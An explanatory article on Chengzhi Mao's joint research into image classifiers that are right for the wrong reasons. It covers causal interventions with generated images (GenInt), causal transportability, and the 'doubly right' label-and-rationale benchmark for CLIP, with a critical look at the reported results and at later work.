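# Chengzhi Mao on causal interventions and models that are right for the right reasons

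## Correct predictions from the wrong evidence

Chengzhi Mao is an assistant professor of computer science at Rutgers University who works on computer vision, language models and the trustworthiness of AI systems. He completed his doctorate at Columbia University in 2023 under Carl Vondrick and Junfeng Yang, and held posts at Google, the research institute Mila and McGill University before joining Rutgers.

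Part of Mao's research, all of it joint work, concerns image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a photograph. A classifier can give the correct name by relying on something other than the object, such as the background, the camera angle or a hand at the edge of the frame. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely expose this, because the test photographs contain the same backgrounds and hands as the training photographs. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Robust Machine Learning by Integrating Context* (2023), Mao writes that neural networks "often learn correlations without reasoning with the right signals". He and his co-authors have tried two remedies. One uses causal intervention to break up misleading correlations, and the other requires a correct reason along with each correct label.

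### What training rewards

Training a classifier starts from a set of n photographs x₁, …, xₙ with their labels y₁, …, yₙ. For each photograph the network f outputs a probability for every category. A loss function ℓ turns that output into a penalty, which is small if the correct label received a high probability and large if it did not. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the average penalty as small as it can:

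(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and the procedure empirical risk minimization. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2021) note in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* that the procedure's guarantee about new photographs holds only when they follow the same distribution as the old ones.

The formula doesn't refer to objects. Training favors any feature that helps predict the label, solely because it lowers the average penalty. Even if shape is the most reliable clue, the object in many photographs is small, blurred or half out of the frame. In those photographs, an informative background usually moves the probabilities in the right direction, so a network that ignored the background would have a higher average penalty on the training set.

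Using every cue in an image, including the background, is sensible when the test photographs resemble the training set. In *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) describe the target of such training as P(Y | X), the probability of the label Y given everything in the image X, and grant that using all the available information gives the best chance of a correct answer. But if most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them, a network that has learned to use the water will do badly on waterbirds standing on land. Staying accurate on data whose correlations differ from those of the training data is called out-of-distribution generalization.

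Sometimes the training data do not favor the right feature at all. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a toy set of five-by-five-pixel images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same color and the three top-middle pixels all had different colors; in the other class, neither was true. Either rule alone gives a perfect score, so accuracy could not determine which one the network learned. The network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training from random settings. When they penalized it for using the corners, it switched to the top-middle rule. They suspect that the corner rule is easier to learn, since four corners can match in only 4 ways while three pixels can differ in 24.

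### The hand and the ladle

Mao, Cha and colleagues open their paper with three photographs that a then state-of-the-art classifier got wrong. The classifier, trained on a standard collection of labeled photographs called ImageNet, mistook a broom for a ladle, a tray for a television and a shoe for a shovel. A hand was holding the broom, and photographs of ladles often show a hand around the handle too.

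To check this diagnosis, Mao, Cha and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a method that colors the regions of an image by how much they contribute to a prediction. In an image of a broom that the classifier had labeled "ladle", they traced the error to the hand. Such heat maps can suggest the cause of an error but not prove it, since a bright patch around a hand also covers part of the handle. Mao, Teotia and colleagues later raised much the same problem in *Doubly Right Object Recognition* (2023), that one highlighted region can contain color, texture and shape at once.

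A hypothetical example with round numbers makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose a training set holds 100 photographs of ladles and 100 of brooms, and that a hand appears in 90 of the ladle photographs and 10 of the broom photographs. Take the crude rule "a hand means ladle, no hand means broom". It gets 90 ladles and 90 brooms right, or 180 of 200, without any information about the shape of either object. Its score then depends entirely on where the hands are:

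| Photographs | Ladles with a hand | Brooms with a hand | Score of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% |
| Proportions reversed | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 10% |
| Hands assigned at random | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |

The link between hands and ladles is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but does not make the label correct. When the proportions are reversed, a rule based on this link does far worse than a coin toss.

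Real networks can lose just as much accuracy. Mao, Cha and colleagues trained a network on a version of MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, in which each digit had its own two background colors. The network scored 99.45% on test images that kept the link between color and digit, but only 8.26% on images without it, below the 10% expected from guessing. Ross and colleagues ran a milder version of the experiment. They put a small gray square in one corner of each image, with a shade that depended on the digit in training and was random in the test. Their network's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 55%, so it must have relied only partly on the spurious correlation and still used the digit to some extent.

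Training on photographs that looked like the last row of the table would solve the problem with hands, because hands would no longer help the network predict the category. But viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting would need the same treatment for every category. Mao, Cha and colleagues consider a balanced collection difficult in general and sometimes impossible, because the world can change after training ends.

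### Seeing a hand and adding one

Hands might appear with ladles because of where the pictures were taken. Suppose the photographer took all the ladle pictures at meals, where someone was usually serving soup, and all the broom pictures in a shop, where most of the brooms leaned against a wall. The occasion determined which object was in the picture and how likely a hand was to appear with it. The occasion is a confounder, an unobserved common cause that makes two things correlate although neither causes the other. It is unobserved because the data set contains only photographs and labels.

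Now suppose an editor adds a hand to every photograph that lacks one. This is an intervention. It sets a variable from outside, which cuts the link between that variable and its usual causes, and the notation for it is do(hand). The objects in the photographs stay as they were, so 100 of the 200 are still ladles. Among the original photographs with a hand, 90 of 100 were ladles. Hence

P(ladle | hand) = 90/100 = 0.9

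P(ladle | do(hand)) = 100/200 = 0.5

The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone enforced x across the whole population, and a randomized experiment measures this probability (Pearl, 2009, *Causal inference in statistics*).

The confounder accounts for the whole gap between 0.9 and 0.5. A meal photograph with a hand always shows a ladle (probability 1), and a shop photograph with a hand never does (probability 0). Observing a hand weights these probabilities by each occasion's share of photographs with hands, which gives 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Adding the hand from outside gives no information about the occasion, so the weights are the shares of meals and shops among all photographs, which gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

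(A skeptic could reply that the ladle itself attracts the hand, since people pick ladles up to use them. The intervention gives 0.5 on that story too. Adding a hand does not turn a broom into a ladle.)

A causal graph represents such a story with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. One arrow runs from the occasion to the hand and another from the occasion to the label. A path therefore connects the hand to the label, going backwards along the first arrow and forwards along the second. A path that leaves its starting variable through an arrow pointing into that variable is called a back-door path. It carries correlation but no causal influence. Intervening on the hand closes the path by removing every arrow into the hand, because the editor now determines what the occasion used to determine.

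In the 2021 paper's more detailed graph, an unobserved confounder points to both the label and the nuisance factors, which change an image without changing what the object is, such as background or viewpoint. The nuisance factors and the object's own features together produce the image, and another arrow runs from the image to the label. This creates a forward route from the hand, through the image, to the label. Mao, Cha and colleagues answer that a forward route is necessary for a causal effect but does not guarantee one. A person who labels the photograph sees the hand and disregards it. Mao and colleagues usually apply the do-notation to the whole image, writing P(y | do(x)) for how the label depends on the image once the confounder no longer influences the image.

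In Pearl's view, even a clever algorithm could not find all this out from the photographs alone, because every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. For example, a table of how often symptoms and diseases occur together does not show whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. People know that the presence of a hand does not make an object a ladle, but the 200 labeled photographs do not contain that knowledge, and more photographs of the same kind would not supply it. A remedy has to add either an assumption about causes or an actual intervention. The 2021 paper attempts an intervention by steering an image generator.

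### Two meanings of "right for the right reasons"

Before Mao's work, machine learning researchers were already complaining about models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. Ross and colleagues point to research from 2007 onward in which human annotators supplied "rationales" to guide a text classifier, and to a 2011 extension to images. They also retell a case that Rich Caruana and co-authors described in 2015, in which a model that predicted hospital readmission for pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma raises the risk, but the patients with asthma had received better care, and the records reflected the effect of that care.

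Ross and colleagues call a model right for the right reasons if its decision rules generalize well to new data and also agree with what experts in the field know. In their method, people mark the parts of an input that should not matter. The training penalty then includes the square of how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in those parts. With the gray squares marked, their digit network recovered the accuracy it had on ordinary digits.

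Such a recovery in accuracy does not by itself show that a model has begun to use the right features. *VisFIS* (2022), a later paper on models that answer questions about images, reports that researchers had found that accuracy gains from this sort of guidance persisted even when the guidance was random. The paper also argues that guidance can help in a meaningful way.

Mao and his co-authors use the phrase "right for the right reasons" in both 2021 and 2023, without citing Ross and colleagues in either paper, but they change its meaning. In 2021 it concerns the used evidence, the image features that in fact determine the model's prediction. Mao, Cha and colleagues conclude that their improved classifier is right for the right reasons because its heat map highlights the shape of the broom. In 2023 the test concerns the stated rationale, the verbal reason that a model gives, or selects from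 a list, for its prediction. "Doubly right" in that paper means that both the label and the stated rationale are correct. The meaning of this term also changed from used evidence to stated rationale. A 2022 conference abstract with the same main title, *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, requires a model to *use* the right reasons and proposes a model that can draw only on features people have approved.

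A model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a classifier recognizes a broom by its bristles, but a separate component that chooses a reason from a list selects "because there is a long, whip-like tail". The classifier used the right evidence, but the stated rationale is absurd. Mao, Teotia and colleagues show a real example of a mismatched reason from CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. CLIP correctly labeled a photograph as a castle, but the stated reason was that there was a wading bird.

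The opposite failure is harder to notice. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "ladle" because of the hand in it, then selects the reason "because there is a deep bowl on a long handle". That description is accurate and is a good reason to call the object a ladle, but if an editor removed the hand, the label would change to "broom". The 2023 set-up does not rule this out, because the model returns the sentences whose numerical representations are closest to the image's. Closeness shows that a sentence fits the image, but doesn't show that the feature it describes produced the label.

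The ladle classifier lacks faithfulness, the degree to which a stated rationale reports the evidence the model used. Removing the hand from the photograph, and separately hiding the bowl, can expose this fault by showing which edit changes the label. Comparing the rationale with the original photograph cannot expose it, because the rationale is accurate. *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference* (2025) still lists faithfulness among the open challenges for methods that explain a visual decision in words.

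## Removing misleading correlations by causal intervention

In 2021, Mao, Cha and colleagues introduced GenInt, short for generative interventions, which tries to change the evidence a model uses without addressing stated rationales. They use an image generator to make a rough substitute for the balanced photographs that nobody can collect.

### Steering the generator

In their causal graph, the back-door path between image and label runs through the nuisance factors and the unobserved confounder behind them. Setting all the nuisance factors from outside would close that path and make P(Y | X) equal to P(Y | do(X)), so ordinary training on the new data would learn the causal relation. In practice, an intervention can set only some of the nuisance factors.

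To test whether ImageNet contains such a confounder, they trained a network to estimate the changes of viewpoint or background used to make a generated image. They then ran it on real ImageNet photographs and predicted each photograph's category from those estimates alone. The predictions were right up to eight times as often as chance. A photograph's viewpoint does not cause its category, so they infer that something else causes both.

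The generator is BigGAN, which learned from labeled ImageNet photographs to produce realistic images of any requested category. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a category y and draw a random vector h₀. BigGAN turns the pair into an image, x = G(h₀, y).
2. Find the main directions in which the activations of the generator's inner layers vary from image to image. An earlier method, GANSpace, had shown that many of these directions correspond to changes of camera or scene, and that one direction has the same visual effect in different categories.
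3. Pick one of the first 60 directions, r, and a random step s′, and shift the activations: h* = h + σ·s′·r − μ. Here σ is the standard deviation along r and μ is an offset.
4. Work back to an input vector h₀* that fits the shifted activations, and generate a new image of the same category, x* = G(h₀*, y).
5. Train the classifier on the original photographs and the generated images together, giving the generated ones a smaller weight.

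The random steps come from the same range for every category, so the size of a step carries no information about the label. Mao, Cha and colleagues set these ranges by eye to keep the images realistic, using roughly −3 to 3 for the first direction and −12 to 12 for the fortieth, but they checked only some of the categories. A person has to judge that the shifted broom is still a broom. On Pearl's account, this causal assumption cannot come from the photographs.

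Steps 2 to 4 are essential because merely sampling more images from BigGAN would enlarge the data set without reducing its bias. BigGAN imitates the joint distribution of images and labels in its training set. If 90 of 100 ladle photographs show a hand, about 90 of 100 generated ladles will too, and a classifier will be just as likely to rely on the hand as before.

Photographs in the original training set also keep their bias. Mao, Cha and colleagues first tried to find the input vector that would make BigGAN reproduce a given photograph, but the reproductions were too poor. A variant of GenInt instead uses style transfer, which repaints one image with the colors and textures of another. In one example, using a steered image of a bagel on a white background as the style turns the background of a photographed hook white. The variant mostly changes backgrounds and context and cannot rotate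 the object.

### The colored digits

The first test used the colored digits on which ordinary training had failed. Mao, Cha and colleagues replaced BigGAN with a conditional variational autoencoder, a different type of generator, and steered it along its two main directions. It produced each digit only in that digit's usual background colors until steering introduced new ones. They then trained classifiers on the generated digits alone and compared them with invariant risk minimization, which looks for a predictor that works equally well in several training environments.

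| Method | Accuracy with the training colors | Accuracy after the colors change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.5% | 8.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 87.3% | 18.5% |
| Unsteered generator | 59.9% | 11.3% |
| Steered generator | 58.5% | 29.6% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of steering, which raises accuracy by 18 points after the color change and lowers it by 1.5 points before. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper that steering weakens a spurious correlation. But training on generated digits instead of real ones lowers accuracy on familiar colors by about 40 points, and with steering the classifier still misreads seven digits in ten when the colors change.

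### A bound that excludes almost nothing

When an intervention is imperfect, nobody can calculate P(y | do(x)) exactly, but a bound may still limit it. The starting point is a result of Pearl's:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

The derivation starts from P(y | do(x)) as the sum over c of P(y | x, c)·P(c), where c stands for the confounder's possible values. Each weight P(c) is the sum of P(c, x), the share of cases in which c and x occur together, and the share in which c occurs without x. The terms weighted by P(c, x) add up to P(x, y), which can be estimated from the data. The other terms cover the cases in which x did not occur, whose total weight is 1 − P(x). If someone had enforced x in those cases, the label might have been y in all of them or in none.

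In the ladle example, P(ladle, hand) is 90/200 = 0.45 and P(hand) is 0.5. The bound therefore puts P(ladle | do(hand)) between 0.45 and 0.95, a range that includes the true value of 0.5.

For an intervention z on the generator, the bound becomes

P(y, x | z) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(y, x | z) + 1 − P(x | z)

The bound on the causal effect has width 1 − P(x | z). Mao, Cha and colleagues conclude that a good intervention makes P(x | z) as large as possible, and choose the number of directions and the size of the steps accordingly.

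Here x is an entire image, and any particular image is very improbable. The best setting that Mao, Cha and colleagues report gives log P(x | z) = −5.162. If that is the natural logarithm of a probability, P(x | z) is about 0.0057 and the bound is about 0.994 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. They picture the bound as useful when the intervals for two labels do not overlap, so that one label is certain to be more probable. That requires P(x | z) to exceed 0.5, because the lower ends of the two intervals can differ by at most P(x | z) and each interval is 1 − P(x | z) wide. The theorem ranks interventions, but at these values it guarantees practically nothing about any classification.

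Even the ranking is open to doubt. They estimate P(x | z) by comparing the features a trained network computes for generated images with those it computes for photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Ladles appear with hands in that set too, so a setting can score well by reproducing the original bias. They note that future work could replace the validation photographs with other images. Higher scores did go along with higher accuracy. With the best-scoring settings, a network trained only on generated images reached 45.06% on ImageNet, against 42.65% for the best unsteered version. This makes the score useful for choosing settings, but it is weak evidence about causes, because using the background also improves a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet's own test photographs.

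### ObjectNet and ImageNet-C

ObjectNet is a set of test photographs whose makers removed several common correlations, including those between objects and their backgrounds or viewpoints. Nobody may train on it. Mao, Cha and colleagues tested on the 113 categories that it shares with ImageNet. These are their results for ResNet-152, a standard image network with 152 layers:

| Training data or method | Crops and flips only | With rotation and color changes |
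|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 30.00% | 37.43% |
| Unsteered generator | 33.17% | 36.37% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of training images) | 34.27% | 38.61% |
| GenInt | 34.47% | 39.21% |
| GenInt with style transfer | 34.69% | 39.38% |

The paper's headline result is a gain of over 9 points, from 30.00% to 39.38%. Most of that gain doesn't require causal intervention, since rotating the ordinary training photographs and varying their colors already brings the baseline to 37.43%. Mixup with the same additions reaches 38.61%, within a point of GenInt. The comparison also favors GenInt because every method except the ImageNet-only baseline received 40 extra epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning.

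Comparing the steered generator with the unsteered one is fairer, since both had the extra training. Steering adds 1.3 points with crops and flips and 2.8 points with the additional changes. On the smaller ResNet-18, GenInt with style transfer beat the ImageNet-only baseline by 1.9 and 2.6 points. So steering probably helps by one to three points. Accuracy on ImageNet itself didn't fall. But classifiers of the time scored about 40 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and GenInt recovered only a small part of that.

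The gains on ImageNet-C were larger. This benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and pixelation, at five intensities, and scales its error score so that AlexNet, an old network, gets 100. For ResNet-18, GenInt lowered the score from 87.16 to 74.68. The unsteered generator lowered it only to 86.48, so the steering mattered. Mao, Cha and colleagues overreach when they take this as further evidence that their classifier learned causes, because nothing in ImageNet links pixelation to a particular category. The improvement shows robustness to damaged images, which a more varied training set could produce without removing any spurious correlation.

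### Averaging over other images

A year later, Mao, Xia and colleagues took a different route. They call it often "overly optimistic" to assume that one can intervene on natural image data, and they cite the 2021 paper among their examples. Their method estimates P(y | do(x)) from ordinary photographs. In their causal graph, a new environment changes how images arise but not how people label them. They prove that P(y | do(x)) then stays the same from one environment to the next, while P(y | x) does not. They also prove that images and labels alone cannot determine P(y | do(x)), so they add three assumptions:

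- An image consists of causal factors, such as the shape of a bird, and spurious ones, such as patches of blue water. Only the spurious ones share a hidden cause with the label.
- A network can compute a representation r of the image that keeps all the causal factors.
- A second network, given r and some other image x′, takes the causal factors from r and the spurious ones from x′, and predicts the label that a person would give to that combination.

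From these they derive

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) Σ_x′ P(y | r, x′) P(x′)

The method computes a representation of the photograph, pairs it with many random training images, predicts a label for each pair, and averages the predictions. A waterbird on land gets paired with bits of both sea and forest, so the background no longer favors either label. Mao, Xia and colleagues keep the second network small and give it x′ only as shuffled patches, which destroys the overall shape. This is meant to encourage the assumed division of work, but doesn't guarantee it.

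On the colored digits, the method reached 51.4% accuracy after the color change, well above GenInt's 29.6%. Mao and his coauthors also tested it on Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto land or water, scored by accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Ordinary training scored 52.0%. The new network scored 71.6% when it used a single random image and 77.9% when it averaged over many. About 20 of the 26 points gained therefore came without the averaging that the causal formula calls for. The digits show the same pattern, with 38.8% accuracy before averaging.

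Results on sketches of ImageNet objects support the theory better. With a representation called SimCLR, the new network's accuracy without averaging was 24.9%, lower than that of ordinary training. Averaging raised it to 29.5%, two points above ordinary training.

### When a spurious feature is worth keeping

Both papers treat the background as something to remove. Elias Bareinboim, a co-author of the 2022 paper, has since developed a more general theory that does not. In *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024) call a representation transportable if the training data and a diagram of which causal mechanisms may differ in a new environment together determine the label's probability there, given that representation.

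A transportable representation can include non-causal features. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give an example with four measurements, one that causes the label and three that are spurious. A representation built from all four predicts the label better than the causal measurement alone, because the causal diagram shows how to correct for the change of environment. In their simulations, this approach beat a predictor that used only the causal measurement, and ordinary training did little better than guessing. By this reasoning, the water behind a bird is useful to anyone who knows how its link to birds will change, but hardly anyone could draw the causal diagram for photographs.

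Later work examines how much one can conclude with less knowledge. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) derives bounds on a classifier's error in an environment that nobody has sampled. Training data alone cannot identify which causal mechanisms stay the same, but *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that under certain assumptions the data still narrow down the best prediction for a new environment. Its algorithm trains a classifier against an adversary that searches for the hardest environment compatible with those assumptions. The algorithm reached 76% on a colored-digit test with the color link reversed, where ordinary training and invariant risk minimization got about 10%. (The test comes from another benchmark suite, so the 76% is not comparable with the 51.4% above.) One of the assumptions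 concerns the unseen environment, so nobody can check it in advance. The paper also notes that, under uniform evaluation, existing methods for this problem do not consistently beat ordinary training.

### Changed backgrounds and viewpoints in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have surpassed Mao's scores on photographs. His 39.4% on ObjectNet was the state of the art in 2021 for classifiers trained on ImageNet. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 79.0% for the model of that name and 80.2% for a rival, PEcore. In both cases, the researchers trained only a simple linear classifier on ImageNet and left the large pretrained network unchanged. DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters and learned from images without labels. Neither score depends on a causal intervention, and the most likely explanation for the jump is larger networks and much broader training data.

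But backgrounds can still mislead models pretrained on that scale. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested several general-purpose models on Waterbirds without training them for the task. For the worst combination of bird and background, CLIP was right only 31.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Qwen3-VL, a newer model that answers questions about images, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background and did significantly worse without that instruction. On images of four dog breeds in unusual settings, however, CLIP often beat the methods designed for the problem. Roder and Schweighofer suggest this is because dogs are common in CLIP's training data and the backgrounds in that test are less strongly tied to the labels.

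Their own remedy is a cruder version of the 2021 idea. It cuts the object out of each training photograph, fills in the hole, and pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds. People mark the object's rough position in a few hundred images (287 for Waterbirds), and a small network learns to find it in the rest. In the hardest version of the test, where no training image shows a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, ordinary training scored 33.4% and background swapping scored 92.2%. Image quality hardly mattered, since filling the holes with scrambled pixels lowered the score by only about 2 points. The elaborate generator of 2021 looks unnecessary, at least for backgrounds.

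*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) applies the same idea to pretraining. A fixed teacher network computes a representation of each object without its background. A student network then learns to produce that representation when the object appears in many random contexts.

Models lose less accuracy when the background changes less. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training image-text models by testing the models on photographs whose backgrounds came from other images of the same category. Accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points, even though the new backgrounds still suited the labels.

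Viewpoint remains a weakness for some models that do well on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 scores 78.6% on ObjectNet, but in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) its performance drops substantially at extreme viewing angles. DINOv3's performance generally drops less, but at those angles it is among the worst models on coat racks and guitar stands.

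*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images and found that even the best at the time often relied on spurious correlations. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with spurious correlations not seen in training but lowered the models' overall performance.

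## Testing for the right label and the right rationale

The causal methods output only a label, so a user can't learn from them why a photograph was labeled a broom. In the 2023 paper, Mao and colleagues test whether a model can select a correct rationale along with a correct label. Ordinary data sets cannot be used to test this because, as Mao and colleagues had argued in the 2022 abstract, the right reason and the spurious correlation both predict the label. Someone therefore has to record which reasons are right.

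### How CLIP matches sentences to photographs

The test relies on CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a photograph into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well the sentence fits the photograph. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

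Radford and colleagues trained both encoders on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. In each step of this contrastive training, they raised the cosine for 32,768 true pairs and lowered it for the roughly one billion mismatched combinations. They had first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognize ImageNet categories about a twelfth as fast.

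To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a ladle", and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an older standard network, without training on any of the 1.28 million labeled photographs used to train ResNet-50. CLIP can score any sentence, including one that gives a reason for the label.

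### Building the benchmark

Mao and colleagues needed photographs with known rationales. Because paying people to write rationales is expensive, they asked GPT-3, a large language model, which visual features help to distinguish each category in a photo. For a volcano, GPT-3 listed a crater at the top, a large cone-shaped mountain and smoke coming from the crater.

Such a list cannot be used to annotate existing photographs, since many pictures of volcanoes don't show a crater. So Mao and colleagues searched Google Images for each category together with each feature, using three wordings, such as "volcano which has a crater at the top". They took the top 50 results and removed duplicates and incorrect images. Each remaining photograph has one label and one accepted rationale, both taken from the search that found it.

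They did this for the categories of six well-known image collections. The new versions, marked with a plus sign, share only the category names with the originals.

| Data set | Categories | Descriptions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 10 | 63 | 2,201 |
| CIFAR-100+ | 100 | 540 | 18,318 |
| Food101+ | 101 | 435 | 15,212 |
| Caltech101+ | 101 | 516 | 16,849 |
| SUN+ (scenes) | 397 | 2,170 | 75,381 |
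| ImageNet+ | 1,000 | 5,810 | 271,016 |

To check the annotations, 20 people looked at 200 randomly chosen images and judged whether the category and the rationale matched each picture. On average they accepted 86.2% of the annotations. Even a perfect model would lose points on the roughly one in seven they rejected.

The check did not test whether the rationale was a good reason for the label, and GPT-3's lists contain some bad reasons. Its list for sashimi includes sushi rice and nori, although sashimi is sliced raw fish served without rice. Among their method's successes, Mao and colleagues show a photograph labeled sashimi because it is "typically made with white rice, fish, and vegetables". GPT-3 also lists aircraft on the deck as a feature of an aircraft carrier. A carrier with an empty deck is still a carrier, so the aircraft are a nuisance factor by the standard of the 2021 paper.

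### Scoring one photograph

CLIP ranks sentences of the form "This is a photo of [category] because there is [rationale]". The candidates combine every category with every rationale, which makes 630 sentences for CIFAR-10+ and 5.81 million for ImageNet+. The five sentences closest to the photograph decide the result. The predicted label is the category that most of them name, and the rationale counts as right if the accepted one appears anywhere among the five. There are four possible outcomes:

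- **RR:** right label, right rationale (doubly right)
- **RW:** right label, wrong rationale
- **WR:** wrong label, right rationale
- **WW:** wrong label, wrong rationale

Suppose a photograph shows a smoking volcano and its accepted rationale is "a crater at the top". The five closest sentences might be these:

| Rank | Category in the sentence | Rationale in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | volcano | a large, cone-shaped mountain |
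| 2 | volcano | smoke rising from the crater |
| 3 | alp | a crater at the top |
| 4 | volcano | lava flowing from the crater |
| 5 | volcano | lush, green vegetation |

"Volcano" wins by four votes to one and the third sentence contains the accepted rationale, so the outcome is RR. That sentence names the wrong category, but the rule checks the label and the rationale separately. If another sentence about a volcano replaced it, the outcome would be RW, even though the cone and the smoke are clearly visible.

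### CLIP's scores

Mao and colleagues tested five versions of CLIP and another image-text model, FLAVA. The largest CLIP was doubly right on 42.57% of CIFAR-10+, about 6% of the three middle-sized data sets, 0.94% of SUN+ and 0.72% of ImageNet+. Increasing CLIP's size mostly improved its labels. The share of correct labels on ImageNet+ (RR plus RW) rose from 41% for the smallest CLIP to 51% for the largest, while the doubly right share rose from 0.61% to 0.72%. On Food101+, the doubly right share fell.

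The longer lists explain part of the gap between data sets. Five different rationales picked at random would include the accepted one 8% of the time on CIFAR-10+, but less than 0.1% of the time on ImageNet+.

Accepting only one rationale per photograph also makes the scores too harsh. Ali Rasekh and two co-authors raise this objection in *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference*, noting that each category has about seven rationales but each image has only one. A photograph can show a cat's round eyes, furry body and triangular face, but if it came from a Google search for round eyes, the other two rationales count as wrong. Paraphrases also count as wrong. CLIP's top three reasons for one volcano were "lush, green vegetation", "lush vegetation" and "dense green canopy", so nearly the same description filled three of the five places.

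Still, this harshness cannot explain a score below 1%. A model that recognized the category could fill all five places with rationales from that category's list, without checking which of them the photograph shows. With seven rationales per category, it would include the accepted one about 71% of the time. The largest CLIP gets half of the ImageNet+ labels right, so this strategy would make it doubly right on roughly 36% of the photographs. It scored 0.72%, so it must usually have picked rationales from other categories' lists. The test therefore also has a weakness, because a model could score well by learning GPT-3's lists, with little attention to the features in each photograph.

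### The why prompt

To improve these scores, Mao and colleagues add a "why prompt". In the versions of CLIP they adapted, the image encoder divides a photograph into patches, which it processes as a sequence of vectors. The why prompt is a small set of extra vectors at the end of that sequence. Training adjusts only these vectors and leaves CLIP's own parameters unchanged. Three vectors were enough for the four smaller data sets, while SUN+ took 100 and ImageNet+ took 30 in each of the encoder's 12 layers.

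They trained on 80% of the photographs and tested on the rest. Each training photograph comes with its own sentence, which contains its label and its accepted rationale. The loss for photograph i is

−log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, tₖ)/τ) ]

Here zᵢ is the vector of the photograph, tᵢ is the vector of its own sentence, and the sum runs over that sentence and the others in the comparison. The constant τ controls how much small differences matter.

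For example, suppose τ is 0.01 and there are only two sentences. One gives a moat as the reason for calling a photograph a castle, and the other gives a wading bird. If the cosine is 0.28 for the moat and 0.30 for the bird, the fraction in brackets is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. If training reverses the two cosines, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The text encoder stays fixed, so training can change the cosines only by moving the photograph's vector.

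The table gives the results before and after training. Label accuracy here is RR plus RW, a sum that the paper does not print.

| Data set | Doubly right, CLIP | Doubly right, why prompt | Label accuracy, CLIP | Label accuracy, why prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10+ | 42.57% | 70.82% | 87.09% | 89.07% |
| CIFAR-100+ | 6.43% | 22.27% | 70.14% | 66.88% |
| Food101+ | 5.73% | 25.25% | 75.80% | 77.08% |
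| Caltech101+ | 5.99% | 23.64% | 72.54% | 76.07% |
| SUN+ | 0.94% | 6.70% | 25.21% | 14.99% |
| ImageNet+ | 0.68% | 3.63% | 43.37% | 25.33% |

(The ImageNet+ row uses a smaller CLIP, which is why its baseline is 0.68% and not 0.72%.)

Doubly right accuracy rises on all six data sets, by a mean of 15 points overall and 20 points on the four smaller ones. *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, a conference poster by Mao and Yang (2023), summarizes this as "improving accuracy by 20%", but the gain is in doubly right accuracy, not label accuracy.

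Mao and colleagues also tested the why prompt on data sets it was not trained on, and doubly right accuracy rose in all 15 of the transfers they report. A prompt trained on ImageNet+ raised it from 4.51% to 16.71% on Caltech101+, and one trained on the scenes of SUN+ raised it from 5.73% to 8.94% on photographs of food. This is evidence that the prompt learns something more general than one data set's list of reasons. But label accuracy fell in both cases, from 70% to 62% on Caltech101+ and from 76% to 61% on the food photographs.

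Mao and colleagues also tested sub-rationales, which are reasons for the rationales. They asked GPT-3 what distinguishes, for example, the tail of a dog, and collected 10,583 more images for the ten CIFAR-10 categories. CLIP got the category, rationale and sub-rationale all right in 0.05% of cases, compared with 26.19% for a newly trained prompt. Some of the sub-rationales are odd, such as one that explains a dog's ears by saying they are wet.

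### The cost in correct labels

On the two largest data sets, the why prompt makes the labels much worse. On ImageNet+, the share of photographs with a right label and a wrong rationale falls by 21 points, but the doubly right share rises by only 3, so label accuracy drops by 18 points. On SUN+, the adapted model finds the accepted rationale for 30% of the photographs and the correct label for only 15%.

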